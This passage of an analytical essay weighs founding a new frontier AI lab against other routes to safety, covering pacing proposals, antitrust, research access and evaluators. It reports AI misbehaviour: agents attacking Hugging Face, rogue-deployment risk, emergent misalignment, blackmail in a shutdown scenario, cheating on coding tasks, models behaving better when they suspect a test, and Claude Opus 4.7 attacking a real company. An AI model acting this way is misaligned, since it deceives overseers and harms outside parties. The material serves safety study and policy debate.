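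The Pentagon dispute shows that a firm's size can also give a government leverage over it, because a firm with large contracts has more to lose. The administration did not withdraw its demand when Anthropic refused. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within a day and said the agreement contained similar limits. If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the refusal may have helped to establish them. But OpenAI also won the business that Anthropic lost.

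The dispute shut Anthropic out only temporarily. Seven months later, Amodei was at the White House with President Trump and the heads of other AI companies. Officials give frontier firms that kind of access because they need what the firms make, whatever they think of the firms' warnings.

### The test of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei tried to use his company's position to slow the whole industry. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two would be valuable because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how AI goes wrong.

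He proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and neither he nor Altman accepted the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered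 the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

Seventeen days after the essay appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This is the best evidence so far for premise (c), because one company's promise became a pledge by six, and Altman said he was matching Anthropic. But the attack on Hugging Face had already given every developer a reason to want outside reassurance. The practice also became weaker as it spread, since the accord does not mention employee-level access and nobody can enforce it.

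### What happened to the pledge

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, although a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. Since mid-October it has given six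 METR researchers access similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data, far more than most outside testers get. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read staff messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The weaker, industry-wide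 accord may thus have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

In October OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators, who depend on such conversations.

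### Slowing down alone

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the accord. Anthropic did not break a promise, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training. But the releases show that agreement on pacing did little to change the competition for customers.

By thezvi's reading of its share prospectus that October, Anthropic would accept only one part of the plan alone, the evaluators. A month later it went a little further, postponing pre-training of its next model and adopting its 14-day wait before new models help to build later ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

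*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by about 1.6 points every six weeks, and 4 points separated the first model from the third in September. Anthropic could therefore fall a place or two if the delay carried through to the finished model, but it would still be in the race.

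The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the one Amodei wants governments to require. He suggested that a law might impose 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic was willing to accept only the shorter delay while its rivals did not have to wait.

Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second one. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but she mentions no matching delay or waiting period. OpenAI had postponed its own training two months earlier, so the timing alone is equally consistent with Anthropic having followed OpenAI.

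### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American competition law makes the second of Amodei's three steps difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts generally treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether it did any good. A pact to postpone models or cap training runs could look much like a limit on output. Companies that violate the act face heavy fines and can owe triple damages to those they harmed, and their executives can go to prison.

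A good motive may not protect firms from antitrust law if they agree to slow AI development. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition is dangerous, which is close to the argument for pacing AI. An agreement to go slowly can also do harm. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so.

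Antitrust law allows each developer to slow down on its own, and allows developers to lobby together for a law that binds them all. Courts are also more tolerant of shared safety standards, whose benefits they weigh against any harm to competition. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but others could still sue. Only Congress can offer full protection, either by exempting such agreements or by setting the limits itself. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

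Antitrust law never forbids one company to stop racing, so it doesn't explain why a firm continues. It does prevent a company from making its restraint conditional on a binding promise from its rivals. That matters a great deal if one firm's restraint achieves little, as in Gan's model.

Critics think the law is right to be suspicious here. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other incumbents, because only rich companies could afford to comply with the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning. A slowdown could both reduce danger and save the leaders billions of dollars in compute, which is a reason for someone else to set its terms. Amodei himself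 says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the solution and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Evaluators cannot play that role if they are not allowed to check whether a company follows its own safety rules.

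### Telling influence from coincidence

Practices that spread just after an accident or just before a summit deadline are poor evidence of influence, because every company had another reason to adopt them. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a better test because it is unusual, it burdens the company, and no government has demanded it. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted something similar before a law required it, and without a new accident of its own, premise (c) would look much stronger. It would look weaker if several frontier models came out and no rival had adopted a wait.

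Documents could show a company's motives, which can't be established from dates alone. Emails from Musk's lawsuit revealed what OpenAI's founders thought about money, and similar records might show whether its managers discussed Anthropic's policy, the British government's request or METR's advice when they wrote their framework. For laws, the strongest evidence would be a provision that Anthropic proposed and legislators adopted over its rivals' objections.

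A founder deciding whether to enter would also need to compare the influence of a safety-focused developer with that of organisations that don't train frontier models. METR helped design the first safety framework, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now give its staff internal access. If developers and officials adopt ideas from such groups as readily as they copy Anthropic, a founder could have much of the same influence without paying for the compute.

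## Which safety research needs a frontier model of one's own

Outside groups may find it harder to do research than to influence developers' policies. Premise (b) is that important safety research needs frontier models. But researchers can study a frontier model without owning one, so whether the premise holds depends on how much access each kind of research needs.

### From a paid account to a training run

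Anyone can study a model through the interface its developer sells. Sending questions and reading the answers is enough to measure what the model can do, how often it gives false or flattering answers, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a test with 10,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each costs $200.

Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a customer's examples. This lets researchers see how new data changes the model's behaviour, but they still can't inspect its internals, and the developer decides which examples to accept.

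Researchers who have a model's weights, or parameters, can measure and alter its internal calculations and retrain it without needing permission. Open-weight models are usually free to download, but the chips to run them cost money. A model with 7 billion parameters runs on one chip at $2 or $3 an hour. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs about eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost roughly $17,500 a month at $3 per chip-hour.

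Researchers who control training choose the data and rewards and can save copies of the model (checkpoints) at every stage, so they can find out when a behaviour began and what caused it. Training costs billions of dollars only at the frontier. With 20 tokens per parameter, 25% utilisation and chips at $2 an hour, pre-training a model with a billion parameters costs about $270, and one with 7 billion costs about $13,000.

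Outside testers of frontier models usually get much less than the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls access "black-box" if testers see only the model's answers, "grey-box" if they also get a limited view of its internals, and "white-box" if they can examine everything and fine-tune the model as they like. Even a limited view makes tests more accurate, because testers can read the probability of each possible answer instead of asking the same question many times. But those probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, so developers have a commercial reason to withhold them.

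### What an outside group found by fine-tuning

The best-known safety result from a fine-tuning interface is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow task badly makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a Berkeley research group, and his colleagues published it in 2025. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws.

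The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as its training would suggest. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For example, it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a killer. El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers rose to 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer model.

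Betley's group also ran controls, which Giordani (2025) describes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the user explained that the flaws were for teaching or research. So the flawed code alone doesn't explain the result, and its apparent purpose seems to matter.

The experiment was also cheap. If the examples averaged 200 tokens, one pass through them would have cost about $30 at OpenAI's 2024 price of $25 per million training tokens.

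Researchers could observe emergent misalignment through OpenAI's interface, but they couldn't determine its cause. To investigate the cause, Giordani, at Princeton, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba in which Betley's group had also found emergent misalignment. He compared the pre-trained model, the assistant Alibaba had trained from it, and that assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The pre-trained and fine-tuned versions both gave a fairly high probability to a harmful answer that the assistant suppressed. He concluded that the fine-tuning had worn away earlier safety training and let older behaviour return, though he acknowledges that his measurements don't prove this. He could make them only because Alibaba had published both the pre-trained model and the assistant.

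### Looking inside Claude

Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study models' internal calculations, had this kind of access to a frontier developer's own models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that Claude processes without writing them down. A language model handles text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, h, to the next. The researchers calculated how a small change in the numbers at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and used the result to translate the numbers into words:

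$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

W_U is the part of the model that turns the final layer's numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The tool, called the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of words the model is inclined to produce, immediately or later.

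One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the pattern was part of the calculation and not just a by-product.

The lens also changed how Anthropic interpreted a staged safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, and someone with a paid account would have seen only this good behaviour. But Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything, and that the model sometimes threatened blackmail when the researchers suppressed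 such patterns.

Other parts of the study needed Anthropic's training records. Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints from an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "trick" and "fraud" appeared in the lens after the model had trained on documents about cheating but before any reinforcement learning. Later safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it. An outsider with only the finished model could not have worked out when the problem started.

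Inventing the lens, by contrast, did not require a frontier model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a replication of the core claims on an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He found that ten short prompts were enough to build a working lens, which should take roughly an hour on one chip for a model of that size. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. A university group could have developed the method for very little money, but only Anthropic, or someone it gave access to the model, could have used it to discover what lay behind Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour.

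### Ten known failures and 28 researchers

Research on failures that people already know how to measure needs even less access. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes using agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

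Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and received scores from a separate program that kept the test questions hidden. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

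Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the improvements across several tests, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of easy trial and error than of who has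 better ideas.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960. At $3 per chip-hour, 150 half-hour training runs add $225. The search for a remedy to one failure therefore cost around $1,200, plus the cost of scoring the models. It required a frontier model only to run the agents, and access through a paid interface was enough for that.

In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, using roughly 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the checkpoint's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The result bears directly on whether today's models can help make more capable successors safe. Customers can't buy unfinished checkpoints of frontier models, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment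 without a developer's help.

### Whether small models are good stand-ins

A small model may be too weak to show the dangers that matter most, such as long deceptions or the ability to tell a test from real use. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that new failures at the frontier have no tests for automated researchers to improve on. Emergent misalignment seemed to be a danger that small models barely show. According to El País, Josep Curto, an academic at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya who was not involved in the original study, said that small models barely changed, while powerful ones linked malicious code to deception and domination.

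A group at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, has since tested this much more widely using only open-weight models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out any that overlapped with the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and those models barely changed. If r is how often the original model misbehaved and r′ how often the fine-tuned one did, the shift is

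$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 50% to 60% gives a shift of 0.2. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the results in order of model size were:

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
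| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Model size doesn't predict the shift, and the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Some of the most extreme results may be misleading. Fine-tuning reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, which could explain why it hardly changed. Ministral-3-14B lost some general ability during fine-tuning, so a few of its bad answers may be plain mistakes.

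Insecure code, the dataset that made emergent misalignment famous, had almost no effect on these models by the original measure. The rate of misaligned answers to Betley's questions averaged 0.00 across the eight models, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. Incorrect financial advice produced 18%, so the general effect did appear in small models. Betley's questions also miss a lot. Domingues and colleagues found that when two fine-tuned models had identical scores on them, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours in 68% of cases.

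Emergent misalignment may also be less stable than early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this effect to differences in answer length. After removing those differences, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Anyone who took the quick recovery at face value might have thought the problem much easier to fix than it is.

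The effect could still be stronger at the frontier. The largest model the ETH group trained had 70 billion parameters, and the group trained each combination of model and dataset only once, because repeating all 104 would have taken far more compute. GPT-4.1 had a higher rate than GPT-4o, which suggests that something about more advanced models can make the problem worse. But these are only two models from one developer, and they may differ in training as well as capability.

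Results from small models carry over to larger ones often enough to be useful, but not reliably. The automated researchers' remedies worked on somewhat larger models, and the Jacobian lens worked on both Claude and a much more accessible model. But insecure code affected GPT-4o far more than the open models, and some of the reinforcement learning methods that Khatri and colleagues tested did not hold up at larger scale. Outsiders can develop methods on small models, but somebody has to test them on a frontier model before anyone relies on them for frontier models.

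Outsiders can do part of that checking themselves, because open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier overall. For dangers that come from capability alone, premise (b) therefore mostly concerns those few months. The delay matters because developers use and sell new models in the meantime, but starting a frontier company is a very expensive way to avoid it.

Waiting for comparable open-weight models doesn't help researchers study dangers that come from one developer's training. An open-weight model may match Claude's test scores without having learned from the same data or rewards, so it may not share Claude's faults. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the behaviour behind several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic found no single cause, but biased reasoning had become less common in its successive models, and it suspected changes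 to its training environments were responsible. Outsiders could not have tested that explanation on another company's model.

The same assessment shows that a developer can own a frontier model and still not find a danger in time. Anthropic had the weights, the training records and a large safety team, yet its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic's access was more useful for investigating the problem afterwards and adding tests that target it directly.

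### Who grants access and who can withdraw it

Outsiders who study frontier models depend heavily on the goodwill of developers and governments.

| Source | What it provides | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Answers and sometimes fine-tuning | The developer, by closing an account or retiring a model |
| Developer's research programme | Free credits or a temporary place inside the company | The developer |
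| Government institute | Tests before release, sometimes with deeper access | The developer while access is voluntary, or the government that funds the institute |
| Public research computing | Chips for running and training models | The government |
| Donated cloud credits | Rented chips or use of a paid interface | The donor, usually by not renewing |
| Downloaded open weights | Full control over a copy of one model | In practice nobody, though the developer may stop publishing new ones |

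OpenAI and Anthropic both give selected outside researchers free credits, which pay for queries to a model but don't give access to its internals. Fellowships can offer more access. Chen and colleagues worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which probably explains how they could experiment on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic chooses its fellows and could end the programme at any time.

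Government institutes have more standing than individual researchers, but usually little power to compel access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders still get access only at developers' discretion. As examples of deeper access, it cites tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and pilot projects by METR and Apollo Research. But the UK institute and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

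European rules may give outsiders more access to models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access might be suitable when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the tests. They think developers could protect their secrets by letting evaluators run approved analyses without copying the weights. This would let outsiders use tools such as the Jacobian lens on an unreleased model, but not change how the developer trained it.

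Public computing can support serious research but not frontier training. Isambard-AI, a British government-funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. One project using the whole machine for a year at 25% utilisation could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, around twice the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But many fields of science share the machine, and it has less than 0.5% of the computing power that Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

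Political support for public computing can also change quickly. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for AI research computing. Five months later it announced plans to expand the same programme twentyfold by 2030. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot began in January 2024 by combining government computers with chips, credits and model access from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who rely on it therefore depend partly on the companies whose models they may want to criticise.

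Public and donated money can also pay for control over training, though on a smaller scale. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The total would pay for about one day of OpenAI's planned compute in 2026. The institute publishes its Olmo models together with their training data, code and checkpoints, so researchers can study when a behaviour appears during training without asking a commercial developer for access.

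### A new company or a place inside an existing one

Only a narrow kind of safety research requires training a frontier model. This includes identifying which stage of frontier training produced a dangerous behaviour, comparing alternative data or rewards at full scale, and testing whether a fix still works after the rest of training. Inspecting a finished model's internals requires access to its weights but not control over its training. Most work on known failures, new analytical tools and the effects of fine-tuning can start on open models or through a paid API.

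The narrow kind is still important. If Anthropic is right that changed training environments made its models' reasoning less biased, then developers can remove some of the most serious problems only during training. Somebody who cares about safety needs to be there when a developer makes choices about training, so premise (b) is right to that extent.

But researchers can work at a frontier developer without founding one. A researcher who joins an existing developer can study its newest model almost immediately, whereas a founder would first have to raise tens of billions of dollars and catch up. The founder's research would also apply mainly to the founder's own models. To learn why Claude or GPT-6 Astra behaves as it does, a researcher needs access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's training.

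Employees have less freedom than founders to set research priorities. Their employer decides how much compute they get and what they may publish, and it can dismiss them, as OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. But a founder would struggle to match the compute available for safety work at a large developer. Based on its sample week, Anthropic uses about $720 million of compute a year for safety. A new firm that devoted half its R&D compute to safety would need an R&D compute budget of more than $1.4 billion a year to match that, which would still be far too little to stay at the frontier. If it raised enough to compete, investors would expect most of the compute to go into better products.

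This research would require a new frontier company only if every existing developer refused to do important experiments or hid the results, and no government could make them cooperate. That was a more plausible worry in 2021, when safety researchers had fewer developers to join. In 2026 Anthropic does such experiments and publishes many of them, including some that make its own models look worse. Premise (b) is therefore a good reason for Anthropic to keep training frontier models and for safety researchers to work at such companies, but a weak reason to found another one.

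## What firms can do for safety without training frontier models

Researchers can do most safety work without owning a frontier model, but they need funding and a developer willing to give them access. Premise (4), that the safety gains do not require frontier training, therefore depends on organisations that can secure both year after year. Some existing organisations test and audit models, while others sell protective tools or try to build a different kind of AI.

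### Evaluators

The non-profit METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Foundations and individual donors provide most of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. It had $13.6 million in revenue and an operating budget of $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*.

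In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR hadn't predicted that attack, but it had described a related danger. It had no power to make a developer act on the warning, and it could examine only companies that agreed to take part, which did not include SpaceXAI.

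METR also struggles to hire excellent researchers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that this was the main limit on its work, and that it was partly a problem of money because pay at AI companies was soaring.

Apollo Research, based in London, tests AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI to test a way of training models not to deceive. Covert misbehaviour fell from 13% of tests to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they thought so. The improvement may therefore be smaller in real use.

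Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026 because, it said, a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. In addition to testing models, Apollo now develops software to monitor AI coding agents. Donations still support its governance work and some of its research.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, was a commercial business from an early stage. It tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks and helps developers prevent theft of their models. Investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures put $80 million into the company, which already had millions of dollars in annual revenue, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m*. OpenAI has cited the company's tests in the safety documents it publishes with new models, and Anthropic used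 Irregular's scoring framework to assess Claude 4, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*.

These sums are tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and METR's entire 2025 operating budget would cover less than an hour and a half of that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million, and that OpenAI might pay $25 million to do similar tests itself. It puts the cost of training GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth. That training figure looks too high, since the $50 billion was meant to cover all of OpenAI's compute for the year. If half of it went to R&D, and final training runs took a tenth to a quarter of the R&D share, they would cost about $2.5 billion to $6 billion.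 Testing would then add 0.4% to 1%, which is still small.

### When tests reached real companies

In 2026, a test by the evaluator Irregular caused the kind of harm that developers hire evaluators to prevent. Irregular asked a model to help a malicious employee break into a company's database. It simulated the company's network and made up its name, but the name matched a real internet domain and the test machines had internet access. In a few runs, models attacked the real company, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed breaches that Irregular traced to the same problem.

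Irregular puts the rate of accidental breaches at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six that had compromised real organisations, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. Even this low rate produces accidents, because evaluators run thousands of simulations before each release. If each run independently carried a one in 23,500 risk, a batch of 10,000 would have a 35% chance of at least one breach, and ten batches would make one almost certain.

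Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to finish a round of tests. It blames the mistake on human oversight rather than the deadline, but a developer rushing to release a model is unlikely to want its evaluator to work more slowly.

Irregular told the developers about the breaches in late July, and they disclosed them one at a time. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular says it timed its own report to respect its customers' disclosure processes. That may be normal for a contractor, but it left the public waiting.

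Better containment would have prevented the harm from the breaches, but the test also exposed a fault in Claude Opus 4.7. In all four runs in which it attacked the real company, the model came across evidence that the system was real and carried on anyway. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore only partly right to argue that the breaches reveal more about how developers manage a supplier than about what their models can do.

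Testing finished models also misses dangers that arise during development. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, and that evaluators need access similar to an employee's. Apollo has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it evaluates models. But Anthropic, which had full access to its own models, admitted that its pre-release checks had missed serious problems.

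### Laws and pledges that create customers

Evaluators have mostly worked for developers that chose to give them access. Illinois will be the first American state to require an outside audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the annual audits do not begin until January 2028.

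The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million a year whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Cooley (2026). At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size would cost about $220 million. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

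An Illinois auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This is closer to a financial audit than to METR's research. A developer could probably pass with a model that outside experts considered dangerous, if it had followed the required procedures. The state has no explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026).

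California has made it easier to become a recognised AI auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can check AI systems for compliance with state law. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards the infrastructure that future audit requirements will need. For now, the laws do more to organise the supply of auditors than to create demand for audits.

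The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed later that month, adds nationwide demand for outside auditors and evaluators but creates no legal duty. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The committee could be useful because it lets evaluators reach directors without going through the managers whose work they criticise. But the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

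The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has objected that no credible audit industry exists yet, Tech Jack Solutions reports. The small number of auditors supports that objection, but a fixed date in 2028 gives investors and accounting firms a reason to train more. The market may stay small. If five developers each paid $5 million for an annual audit, an illustrative price, the market would total $25 million a year. An auditor with two of them as clients would lose half its audit income if one left.

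### Auditors who work for the firms they judge

That dependence could make an auditor reluctant to report bad news. Illinois allows no financial tie between auditor and developer except the fee, which cannot depend on the findings, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer still chooses its auditor, so a strict auditor may lose next year's contract.

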